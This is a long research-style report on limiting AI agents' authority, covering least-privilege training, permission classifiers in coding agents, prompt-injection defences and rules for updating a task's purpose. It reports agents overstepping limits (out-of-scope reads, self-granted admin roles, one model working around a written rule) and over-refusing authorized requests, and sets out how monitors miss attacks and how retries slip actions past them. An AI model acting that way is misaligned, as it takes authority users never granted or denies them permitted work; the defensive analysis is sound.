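One response is to train agents to use less authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, did this with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of risk, such as changing data, reading secrets or leaving lasting effects. A run's score for each kind is the highest that any of its actions reached. They then subtract what the task needs:

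*Δ*(*τ*, *x*) = max(**z**(*τ*) − **z**req(*x*), 0)

Here *τ* is the run, *x* is the task, **z**(*τ*) contains the run's six scores, and **z**req(*x*) contains the levels people judged sufficient for the task. The training penalises only the excess, so an agent is not penalised for changing a file when the task requires it. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the model completed more tasks than before.

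These gains came from tasks similar to the training tasks. On ToolPrivBench, the trained model overstepped in 45.0% of cases, barely less than the original model's 45.2%. Training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.05%, and adding an instruction to prefer lower privileges lowered it to 26.65%. Tu and Tu conclude that training should complement permission gates, not replace them.

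A model that relies on its own judgment can also become too cautious. In *SudoBench* (2026), when models received information about who had authorized what, they refused about 91% of unauthorized requests but carried out only 54% to 58% of authorized ones. Some authorized requests failed because the run reached its turn limit. In other cases, the model refused because the data looked sensitive, even though the user was entitled to it.

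An easier step is to tell the agent the limits of its task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the description of the permitted scope from 76 requests, and one model's share of runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. In a larger and more varied set of tasks, the effect for that model was only 2.6 percentage points. Lim and Neo added a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Two of their three models then stopped doing either, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs. In one of these, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

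Outside enforcement doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation, as long as the agent can't undo it. The agents could undo the read-only setting on those files. The framework an agent runs in can also make a large difference. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks turned off, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing. Completion was no lower in OpenHands, excluding runs that timed out. In AuthorizationBench, where agents could ask but didn't have to, OpenHands did only slightly better than the other two frameworks.

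Some added structures work less well. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into a framework that plans before executing, drift fell from 60.5% to 7.7%, but completion also fell, from 92.5% to 24.4%. *PRISM* (2026) describes a narrower intervention that assigns each task to a role with a limited set of tools before the agent starts. This reduced authority per role by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of tasks.

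Dana's company would need its accounting system to limit which records the agent may read, starting with the first call. Restricting the agent's tools wouldn't have kept it away from the contracts, because it opens contracts and invoices with the same tool. Training is more useful for choices that no rule covers, such as whether to fetch the delivery note or ask Dana first. But even at a rate of 0.79%, a trained agent would exceed its authority about eight times in every thousand tasks, so a company with confidential records can't rely on training alone.

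## How often per-action checks are wrong, and what the errors cost

A limit enforced from outside works only if the system correctly identifies which actions belong to the task. The system can err by allowing an action outside the purpose, such as opening another supplier's contract (a miss), or by blocking one inside it, such as fetching the delivery note (a false refusal). The miss rate is the share of out-of-purpose actions that the system allows, and the false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate actions that it blocks. Making a check stricter usually lowers the miss rate but raises the false-refusal rate.

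### Asking a model whether each call helps

The most direct way to check purpose is to have a language model judge each call against the user's request. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built to defend against prompt injection.

1. A model extracts every instruction from each new message, including implicit ones. Instructions from the user go on a list of user tasks.
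2. The model scores each instruction in a tool result, and each step or call the agent proposes, from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each user task.
3. If an instruction's scores add up to zero, it counts as misaligned.
4. A misaligned tool call doesn't run. The agent gets a warning and a reminder of the user's tasks, and can try something else.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the strongest of three attacks succeeded in 47.69% of cases without the shield and 2.07% with it. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.07% of tasks without the shield and 73.20% with it. False refusals therefore didn't reduce the number of completed tasks overall, although the experiment didn't measure them directly.

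These results are from 2024 and cover one trial per task on one benchmark. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt to the shield, but they didn't test this. Two later papers, *Compromise Is Not Consequence* and the survey by Zhou and Zhang, compare Task Shield with other designs but don't rerun it.

The tests also didn't measure drift, and the scoring rule is lenient about it because any score above zero passes. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to share the project budget, and a search through recent files gets a medium score as a reasonable attempt to find it. Opening other suppliers' contracts would probably score above zero too, since they might explain a price difference. Zhou and Zhang had this defence in mind when they distinguished relevance from authority.

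### Separating the agent's decision from its effect

An attack can fail because the agent ignores the malicious text, because the agent obeys it but its request is refused, or because the request fails for an unrelated reason. The attack's success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* separates them by submitting exactly the same agent request under different authorization rules.

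Let *q* = (*a*, *r*, *x*) be a request with action *a*, resource *r* and arguments *x*. *I*ₜ is the set of requests that task *t* permits, and *Y*(*q*, *p*) is the result of the request under policy *p*. The study records

*C*(*q*, *t*) = 1 if *q* ∉ *I*ₜ, and 0 otherwise

*H*(*q*, *p*, *t*) = *C*(*q*, *t*) if *Y*(*q*, *p*) = executed, and 0 otherwise

*C* marks a compromised decision, and *H* marks a harmful decision that was executed. Changing the policy can change *H* but not *C*, because the request stays the same.

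The study used 128 hand-written scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small models ran each scenario ten times. An agent fetched content containing a malicious instruction, then chose its next request. The researcher froze that request and replayed it under four conditions, resetting the service to the same state before each replay.

| Condition | What the service checks | Harmful requests executed | Median time per request |
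|---|---|---|---|
| Broad token | Signature, task and expiry, but not the action or resource | 1,649 | 2.00–2.10 ms |
| Scoped token | Also whether the task permits this action on this resource | 0 | 1.85–2.03 ms |
| Sender-constrained token | The same scope, plus proof that the caller holds a private key | 0 | 1.31–1.76 ms |
| External policy engine | The same scope, decided by a separate program | 0 | 14.41–24.42 ms |

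(The times cover different mixes of refused and completed requests, so they don't show that stronger security is faster.)

The models made 2,054 out-of-scope requests after reading the malicious text. About a fifth of these requests failed even with the broad token, for instance because the agent had named a calendar that didn't exist. An experiment that compared only final outcomes might have credited those failures to the defence. The defence wrongly refused none of the 2,463 permitted requests.

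The zeros are expected because the researcher had written the correct permissions for every task, whereas models that wrote intent certificates often identified the wrong records. Even a correct list of actions and resources still allows some errors. In a pilot, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice, and both payments were within scope.

The models were also small, at 3 to 8 billion parameters. In an incomplete extension to two larger hosted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, neither model made a valid out-of-scope request after reading the malicious text, so the authorization rules had nothing to block.

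### Permission classifiers in coding agents

Developers can't list the permitted actions for every programming job. Coding agents therefore used to ask the user before each risky command, and some now have a second model check it instead. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this is called auto mode. It has been the default mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

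Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks most actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools. Reading files, searching them and editing files inside the project need no check. The classifier's first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, a second stage reconsiders the action using written reasoning.

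| | Ordinary actions refused | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false refusals but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions that agents attempted in real sessions at Anthropic, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

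Even a false-refusal rate of 0.4% can produce more wrong refusals than right ones, because nearly all actions are legitimate. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 exceed the user's request. At these rates, the classifier would stop about eight of them and about 40 legitimate actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The same difficulty in interpreting a request arises when judging whether a supplier's contract falls within the purpose "check the invoice".

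The classifier's errors also depend on what it reads. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls, so the agent can't argue for an action and a note in a file can't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. The classifier missed the least overreach when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

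*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network, and the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond those limits. It denied 90.3% of simulated overreaching actions. For prompt injections, it denied 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say many of the extra misses were too minor to block.

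They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% may not all be errors, since users may have approved some requests that should have been refused.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests in which Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The auto mode classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks turned off, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result and the classifier explains very little.

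Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much delay each check adds. Trębacz and colleagues say only that OpenAI monitors it. A classifier needs at least one extra model call, whereas the external policy engine in the replay study answered within 25 milliseconds. Anthropic describes the amount of extra text its classifier processes as small, and stopped charging most subscribers for it in August 2026.

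### How carefully people read permission prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from 93% in its earlier account. A classifier that misses 17% of overreaching actions sounds poor compared with a careful person, but these users may not be checking carefully. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that, since most commands are probably safe.

In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

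The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and the company that ran the study sells the classifier. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue. Participants in Yan's study who approved each action did much better, probably because people watch more closely when problems are common and the list is short.

Many users have stopped reading permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 43% of active command-line users have a standing rule that lets the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habit among OpenAI staff.

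The same users pay more attention to some other requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This may simply be because users can reject a plan for being poor, even if it isn't dangerous. But the difference does suggest that Dana would give one question about a payment more thought than fifty questions about opening files.

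### How small errors add up

An agent can make a hundred calls in a session, so the error rate per call understates what a user experiences. If a check wrongly refuses each legitimate action with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then the probability of at least one false refusal in *n* checks is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At *p* = 1% and *n* = 100 this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| False refusals per check | 20 checks | 100 checks | 500 checks |
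|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 29.5% |
| 0.4% | 7.7% | 33.0% | 86.5% |
| 1% | 18.2% | 63.4% | 99.3% |

At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, a third of sessions with 100 checks would have at least one false refusal.

In auto mode, a refusal goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way, so Anthropic estimates that a refusal typically leads to one retry. The system asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the run, which could happen hours into a job and leave the rest unfinished.

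Retries also give an agent more chances to get a bad action through. If a check misses 17% of bad actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three times gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. This is a good reason to set a low limit on repeated refusals and to tell the agent, as Codex does, not to pursue the same result by a workaround.

### When errors come in clusters

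Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the checker has misread Dana's request as excluding delivery notes, it will probably refuse the delivery note every time. False refusals still average one per 100 checks when *p* is 1%, but they occur in fewer sessions.

Suppose nine sessions in ten have no false refusals at all, and in the tenth each check has a 10% chance of one. The overall rate is still 1%. Only about 10% of sessions with 100 checks now have any false refusals, but those sessions have ten on average. More generally, if each session has its own error rate and errors are independent within it, the share of sessions affected can't exceed the 63% in the simple calculation. (The function (1 − *p*)ⁿ is convex, so its average over sessions is at least its value at the average rate.)

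A company may prefer false refusals to cluster in certain sessions, because it can look for what those sessions have in common and correct a rule. But the agent is close to useless for a person whose job falls in a cluster. If false refusals were independent and occurred in 0.4% of checks, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three checks. If an agent reaches a limit of three consecutive refusals in practice, either the checker has misunderstood the task or the agent is persisting with something it shouldn't do.

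Data from real use doesn't yet show how clustered the errors are. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a team that uses Claude Code daily found refusals in about 10% of the session transcripts it analyzed. Independent errors at a rate of 0.4% per check would produce that figure if sessions averaged about 26 checks. Longer sessions with clustered errors would also produce it, and some of the refusals were presumably correct.

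A second check helps less if it tends to miss the same actions as the first. The tester study allows a rough test of this. People caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with almost 15% of those it caught. So the commands that got past the classifier were harder for people to notice too, and requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Two models may share even more blind spots, particularly if the same model is both agent and checker, as in the Task Shield experiments.

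### Hospitals that let staff override a refusal

Hospitals dealt with false refusals long before AI agents existed. A doctor who can't open a record in an emergency may harm a patient, so many systems let staff override a refusal by giving a reason, which goes into a log for later review. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that a bypass seems necessary because care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules.

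*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's patient record system and found that staff used overrides, which were supposed to be rare, too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was also too large to audit for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites figures from a Norwegian study of access control, in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had authorized themselves to open records, together covering roughly half of 100,000 patients.

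Review after the fact provided much less protection than the design assumed. In a simulation for a large hospital, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* found that auditing the whole access log was infeasible and that checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job.

Overrides also become a habit outside emergencies. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets, describes nurses using overrides to avoid inconveniences such as queues. One remedy it reports is issuing prescriptions on time, so that nurses have less need to bypass the pharmacist's check.

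Agents would probably make this worse. A nurse has to stop and type a reason, and may worry about explaining it to a manager, while an agent can produce a plausible reason to override every refusal almost instantly and isn't deterred by the prospect of an audit. If Dana's agent could override a refusal by writing "needed to explain a price difference", it could open every contract in the company, and the log would show a plausible reason for each one.

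An exception for an agent should therefore be narrow and come from someone other than the agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a workable way to do this. After a refusal, the user can pick one recent action and approve it for a single retry. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions. The reviewer checks the action again, with the user's approval as part of the evidence, and can still refuse if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

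Frequent exceptions are also evidence that the rule is wrong. The 2009 thesis concludes that access control should follow how care is actually delivered. OpenAI similarly advises companies to adjust the sandbox if too many routine actions need review. If users in Dana's department approve the delivery note every time, the company should add delivery notes to the invoice check.

### Checking every action or only the consequential ones

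Checking fewer actions is the simplest way to reduce false refusals. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The reviewer refused about 1% of the actions it reviewed, or 0.07% of all actions. If it had checked all 10,000 and refused them at the same rate, it would have refused about 97 instead of seven. The real number would probably be lower, because actions inside the sandbox are mostly easier to approve, but each additional check would still have added a model call.

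The saving depends on the unchecked actions being harmless. That is often a reasonable assumption in a coding project, since version control lets a developer undo a bad edit. It is less reasonable for reading, because nobody can undo an agent's reading of a confidential contract, and reading is also where agents in the Authorization Drift Benchmark overstepped most often.

Whether an action is consequential can also depend on details outside the call. In Anthropic's example, uploading code may be routine if the destination is the team's private repository but a leak if the repository is public. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether the destination is public before deciding. Similarly, a payment system can't verify from the amount alone that 4,200 pounds is going to the right supplier.

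Checking every action is more practical when the check is a fixed rule. Dana's accounting system could compare the supplier on each requested record with the supplier on invoice 317, which would take milliseconds and give the same answer every time. The company could then ask a model or Dana to judge only the few calls that send data out, change a record or spend money. The rule would still wrongly refuse a delivery note filed under the haulage company's name, and someone would have to notice and correct the mistake.

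## Who may change the declared purpose during a session

Every check on an agent's actions depends on a record of what the agent is supposed to be doing. In Dana's session, that record should have changed when she asked for the payment and again when she cancelled it. If the system freezes the purpose at the start, as an exact grant does, it blocks the payment until she signs a new task. If the agent can edit the purpose, it can authorize itself, which makes the check worthless.

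### How an agent can authorize itself

An agent can widen its own authority without changing the `purpose` field. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent that installs a software package can then do anything the package can do. Some agents can also register new tools or rewrite their own instructions. After any of these changes, the earlier approval no longer describes the running agent. If an injected instruction causes the change, the damage goes beyond one bad action because the agent keeps the extra authority for the rest of the session.

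In an internal example from Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The auto mode classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. By default, auto mode also blocks an agent from changing its own permission settings. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "Cancel my job" doesn't authorize the agent to cancel whichever job has the most similar name.

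Delegation also gives an agent a way to introduce a task the user did not authorize. When a main agent hands work to a sub-agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorized to a checker watching the sub-agent. Anthropic therefore runs a check when the main agent delegates, while the check can still identify the task as the agent's own choice.

### How well agents follow a user who changes the task

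Perhaps nobody needs to maintain a separate record, because the agent can work out what Dana now wants from her latest message. Several 2026 benchmarks test this ability.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, introduced IntentFlux in September. It represents a request as a set of goals, *G*, which the user can edit in three ways:

- Add(*g*): *G* becomes *G* ∪ {*g*}
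- Delete(*g*): *G* becomes *G* \ {*g*}
- Replace(*g*, *g*′): *G* becomes (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′}

The researchers take a task that already has an automatic grader and write a conversation whose edits lead to exactly that task. During the conversation, a simulated user replaces some earlier values and withdraws some earlier constraints. The benchmark includes a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade.

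Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final request in one message, and 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most edits. Conversation length explains little of this drop. In a control, the user stated the final request first and then added the same number of turns without changing anything. The average score in the control was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for a conversation with edits.

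The effect was weaker on tool-use tasks, which matter most for agents. In a larger run with one model, scores on tool-calling tasks rose slightly as edits increased, from 0.657 to 0.705, while scores on programming and maths fell sharply. In a live environment with tools, a model's partial-credit score fell by about 0.10, but it fully completed as many tasks as before.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, published in July, separate three kinds of change. The user can reveal a detail late, revise a detail, or switch to a related task that reuses some of the earlier details. Like IntentFlux, the study works backwards from problems with known answers. These are GPT 5.5's scores when each kind of change happens twice:

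| Change | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Details revealed late | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

(The software column covers only 50 tasks, so the gap between 86% and 90% is two tasks.)

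Dana's move from checking the invoice to paying it is a task switch, the hardest single change for maths and database queries. Tack and colleagues also asked an older model, GPT 5.1, to state the user's current intent after each turn of the maths conversations. It was right 96% to 98% of the time when details had changed, but 89% after one task switch and 82% after two. A system that asked the agent for its current purpose would inherit similar errors.

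*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with 181 web tasks. The user changes the request at set stages of the task, such as after the first search results, so that faster and slower agents receive the changes at comparable points. A change can add a requirement, replace one, or replace one only if some condition holds. For example, a user who wanted a daytime flight may accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

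The five models in DynaRev met every requirement in 28.2% to 43.1% of tasks. Immediately after a change, they responded appropriately 67% to 69% of the time. But much of the difficulty lies in the web tasks themselves. For 30 tasks that only added requirements, DynaRev also tested the models with all the requirements in one message. Delivering them gradually improved the result in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in the rest.

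An agent does much worse when it never receives the user's change. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents interrupted during web tasks with agents that carried on with the original request. When the user had corrected a mistake in the request, most models that missed the correction almost never achieved what the user finally wanted. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in over half of the tasks when it received the correction.

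### What these scores imply for authorization

All four benchmarks grade how well the agent did the task, and none counts unauthorized actions. An agent can fail a task through bad arithmetic without exceeding its authority, or get the right result after using a permission the user had withdrawn. Since every change in these tests comes from the user, the tests also don't show whether an agent can distinguish Dana's revision from a note in an invoice.

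Old instructions keep influencing agents after the user has replaced them, so Dana's company can't assume an agent will stop using a permission when her latest message withdraws it. Giving the agent an up-to-date summary helps only partly. In IntentFlux, a tracker that listed the current goals raised one model's score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly correct list raised it to 0.549, still well short of the 0.778 for a single message. The enforcement point itself therefore needs to use the current record.

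*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both task success and authorization in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Without extra protection, Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 72% of the airline tasks, but only 50% without making a change that broke the rules or that the customer had not authorized. A benchmark that measured only completion would have counted the other 22% as successes.

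The system records what the user has authorized and which later decisions depend on it. If a customer changes one passenger's travel date, the system cancels the approval for that passenger's flight but keeps the other passenger's approvals. Across three models and 492 runs, the number of runs with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8.

A second test shows why the system keeps some approvals. The researchers changed the user's permissions or the facts before an agent's proposed action and allowed up to four follow-up requests for missing information or approval. Reusing old approvals led to 702 unsafe executions. Discarding all of them prevented unsafe executions but safely completed only 25% of cases, because the requests ran out. Discarding only the affected approvals also prevented unsafe executions and safely completed 91.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues built these cases to test their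 own design, which works only if developers correctly specify what each action depends on.

### Rules for updating a purpose

The first common rule is that only the principal's authenticated messages can change the purpose. In the system of Wang and colleagues, a tool result can supply a fact but can't grant authority. If a fare rises to $120 and the customer's limit is $100, the agent may not book it unless the customer raises the limit. Zhu and Wang apply a similar rule to their intent certificates, which can only narrow existing permissions. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's track record. Nothing the agent does can raise the ceiling the user set. A run of successes within a session may show that the agent is reliable, but some security claims also need outside evidence, such as an independent audit.

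Authentication proves that Dana sent a message, but not that she wrote all of it. If she pastes in a supplier's email and asks the agent to deal with it, the system receives the supplier's words as part of her authenticated message. To keep those words from changing the declared purpose, the interface would have to mark pasted text as material to read, and the system would have to take the purpose only from what Dana wrote herself.

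The second rule is that a narrower purpose takes effect at once, while a wider one needs approval first. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes this rule for whole organisations. Either of two officials can lower a spending limit immediately and notify others afterwards, but raising it requires a formal proposal and signatures from both. The justification is that refusing by default creates no new security risk. Refusal can still do harm, for example by stopping a payment on the day it is due, so the model also tracks how restrictions affect availability.

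Dana's company can also use this rule to help decide who else may change her agent's task. It could let anyone in the accounts department stop a payment but allow only Dana and her manager to extend the task, within limits that neither can exceed.

Whether a change narrows or widens the purpose depends on how it affects the agent's permissions, which may not be obvious from the form of the edit. If Dana adds "only look at this supplier", the purpose gets narrower, but if she adds "and pay the invoice", it gets wider. Replacing invoice 317 with invoice 318 removes one permission and grants another, so it needs approval even though the agent has no more permissions than before.

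### Progent's automatic sorting of updates

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) automates this distinction. A language model writes the agent's policy and proposes changes to it, but can't approve an expansion.

1. The model reads the user's task and the descriptions of the tools, then writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The system blocks everything else.
2. After each call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update. It doesn't see the result of the call at this point.
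3. If an update seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that tests logical conditions, looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block.
5. If there is no such call, the new policy takes effect. Otherwise, it needs approval.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

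*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This holds even if a malicious note has manipulated the model that writes the updates. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticised Progent's updates for relying on careful prompting and proposed having a separate, isolated model check them. A solver is better suited to this check because text in an invoice cannot change how it evaluates an update.

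Automatic narrowing can still go wrong. Suppose Dana has approved a payment to any existing supplier, and a note leads the model to narrow the policy to the wrong supplier. The solver accepts the change because the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and the agent can then pay only that supplier.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. This result is weak evidence about the approval rule, because the test approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion.

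Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that users would face few questions, but the number is probably low because Progent allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in advance and very few AgentDojo tasks require a change of plan. If Dana's company classed its document reader as non-sensitive, the same rule would let the agent open the other suppliers' contracts without asking.

Wang and colleagues also tested Progent on their customer service tasks to compare it with their own system. With Progent, unsafe changes occurred in 45 of the 492 runs, compared with 75 without protection. In the shop tasks, Progent reduced the share that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed from 87.7% to 63.2%.

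### DRIFT's revisable plan

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets a model approve some expansions without asking the user. Before the agent reads any outside data, a planner turns the request into an expected sequence of tool calls, with a checklist of arguments for each. The agent may depart from this sequence to read data, but if it departs to change data or contact someone, a model judges whether the call fits the user's original intent. If it does, the system adds the call to the plan; otherwise, it asks the user. A separate isolator removes from tool results any instructions that conflict with the user's request.

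Tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, put numbers on the choice between a fixed purpose and a changeable one.

| Setup | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Revisable plan | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Revisable plan and isolator | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Making the plan revisable recovered most of the lost tasks but more than doubled the rate of successful attacks. Adding the isolator then brought that rate below the fixed plan's. An attack written to fool the isolator raised the rate only to about 2%. The test treated every question to the user as a refusal, so a real user might have let the agent finish more tasks. DRIFT did better than Progent on AgentDyn, though neither did well.

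DRIFT has no equivalent of Progent's solver, so a model's misjudgment can widen the plan without anyone's approval. It also approves all extra reading, which was the most common kind of drift in the Authorization Drift Benchmark. DRIFT was designed to defend against prompt injection, for which reading is the less dangerous category, but it doesn't protect Dana against the first event in her session.

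Neither system's own tests included a user who changes the task. Both derive their limits from one request and adapt them to what the agent finds, so they handle refinements of a task better than changes to it. When Dana asks for the payment, DRIFT as described would compare it with her original request to check an invoice. To compare the payment with her new request instead, the system would have to replace the original request and derive a new plan.

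Dana's message is enough to authorize a payment, but it doesn't show that she has accepted the details. Wang and colleagues require the user to separately confirm consequences that the system has worked out. In their example, a customer who uses a $500 nonrefundable certificate for a $348 fare has to accept losing the remaining $152. Unsafe changes occurred in 18 of 150 airline runs without this step, compared with 6 with it. Dana should likewise see the amount and the account before the payment goes ahead.

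### The GDPR's test for a new purpose

Data protection law has its own test for whether a new purpose is close enough to an old one. Under the GDPR, organisations may not process personal data in a way that is "incompatible" with the purposes for which they collected it. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility, which IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, presents as questions organisations can ask themselves. Dana's case mostly involves commercial data, but the factors can apply by analogy.

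| Factor | Paying the invoice | Reading other suppliers' contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since companies check invoices in order to pay them | Weak, since the contracts only might explain a price |
| Context of collection | The supplier sent the invoice to get paid | Each supplier agreed its terms for its own dealings |
| Nature of the data | Bank details | Confidential prices |
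| Possible consequences | Money could go to the wrong account | One supplier's terms could appear in a report about another |
| Safeguards | Dana confirms the amount and account | None so far |

The factors favour the payment and count against the contracts. Unlike the planning audit, they take account of confidentiality and the other suppliers' interests.

They would make a poor runtime check, however. The law sets no weights or threshold for them, so two careful people can disagree. Someone also has to predict consequences and decide what the people concerned would reasonably expect, and an agent that did this would be judging its own request. IMY also tells organisations to inform people before the new processing begins, which is hard to do between two tool calls.

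The test also can't be used when processing rests on consent. People consent to specific purposes, so an organisation can't use the five factors to extend their consent to other purposes, according to data protection guidelines from the European project PANELFIT. Dana's grant to her agent resembles consent in this respect, which supports asking her before widening it. If a new purpose is incompatible, IMY says the organisation has to start again and find a new legal basis.

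The factors are more useful to a company deciding in advance which tasks may lead to which others. The GDPR also settles some cases in advance by treating archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible purposes, provided there are safeguards. Dana's company could decide that an invoice check may lead to payment of the same invoice if the person who requested the check also requests the payment.

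PANELFIT also warns of "function creep", in which a system gains features one by one until it is processing data for purposes nobody originally specified. An agent's task can grow the same way through small, reasonable revisions. Under the GDPR, a new purpose is compared with the initial one, and a company could let Dana make the same comparison by showing her first request alongside each proposed extension.

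### The rules applied to Dana's session

| Event | Source of the change | Effect on the purpose | Result under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent opens other suppliers' contracts | The agent | Wider | Refuse, or ask Dana before the agent reads anything |
| 2. The agent changes the bank details | A note in the invoice | Wider | Refuse, because the note has no authority to change the purpose |
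| 3. Dana asks for the payment | Dana's authenticated message | Wider | Update the purpose, then have her confirm the amount and account |
| 4. Dana cancels the payment | Dana's authenticated message | Narrower | End the permission at once, and ask the payments system to cancel the queued payment |

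## What a refusal or withdrawal can still stop

When Dana cancels the payment, the company only has to change a record to end the agent's permission. Stopping the payment is harder, because the payments system checked the request before she changed her mind and will carry it out afterwards. Her cancellation works only if something can still stop the payment between the check and the commit, the moment an action takes effect in the outside system.

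### Fifteen minutes in the payment queue

Suppose the payments system sends its payments in batches.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:20 | The agent receives an access token that lasts one hour |
| 14:45 | The agent submits the payment. The payments system checks it, accepts it and puts it in the queue |
| 14:50 | Dana cancels |
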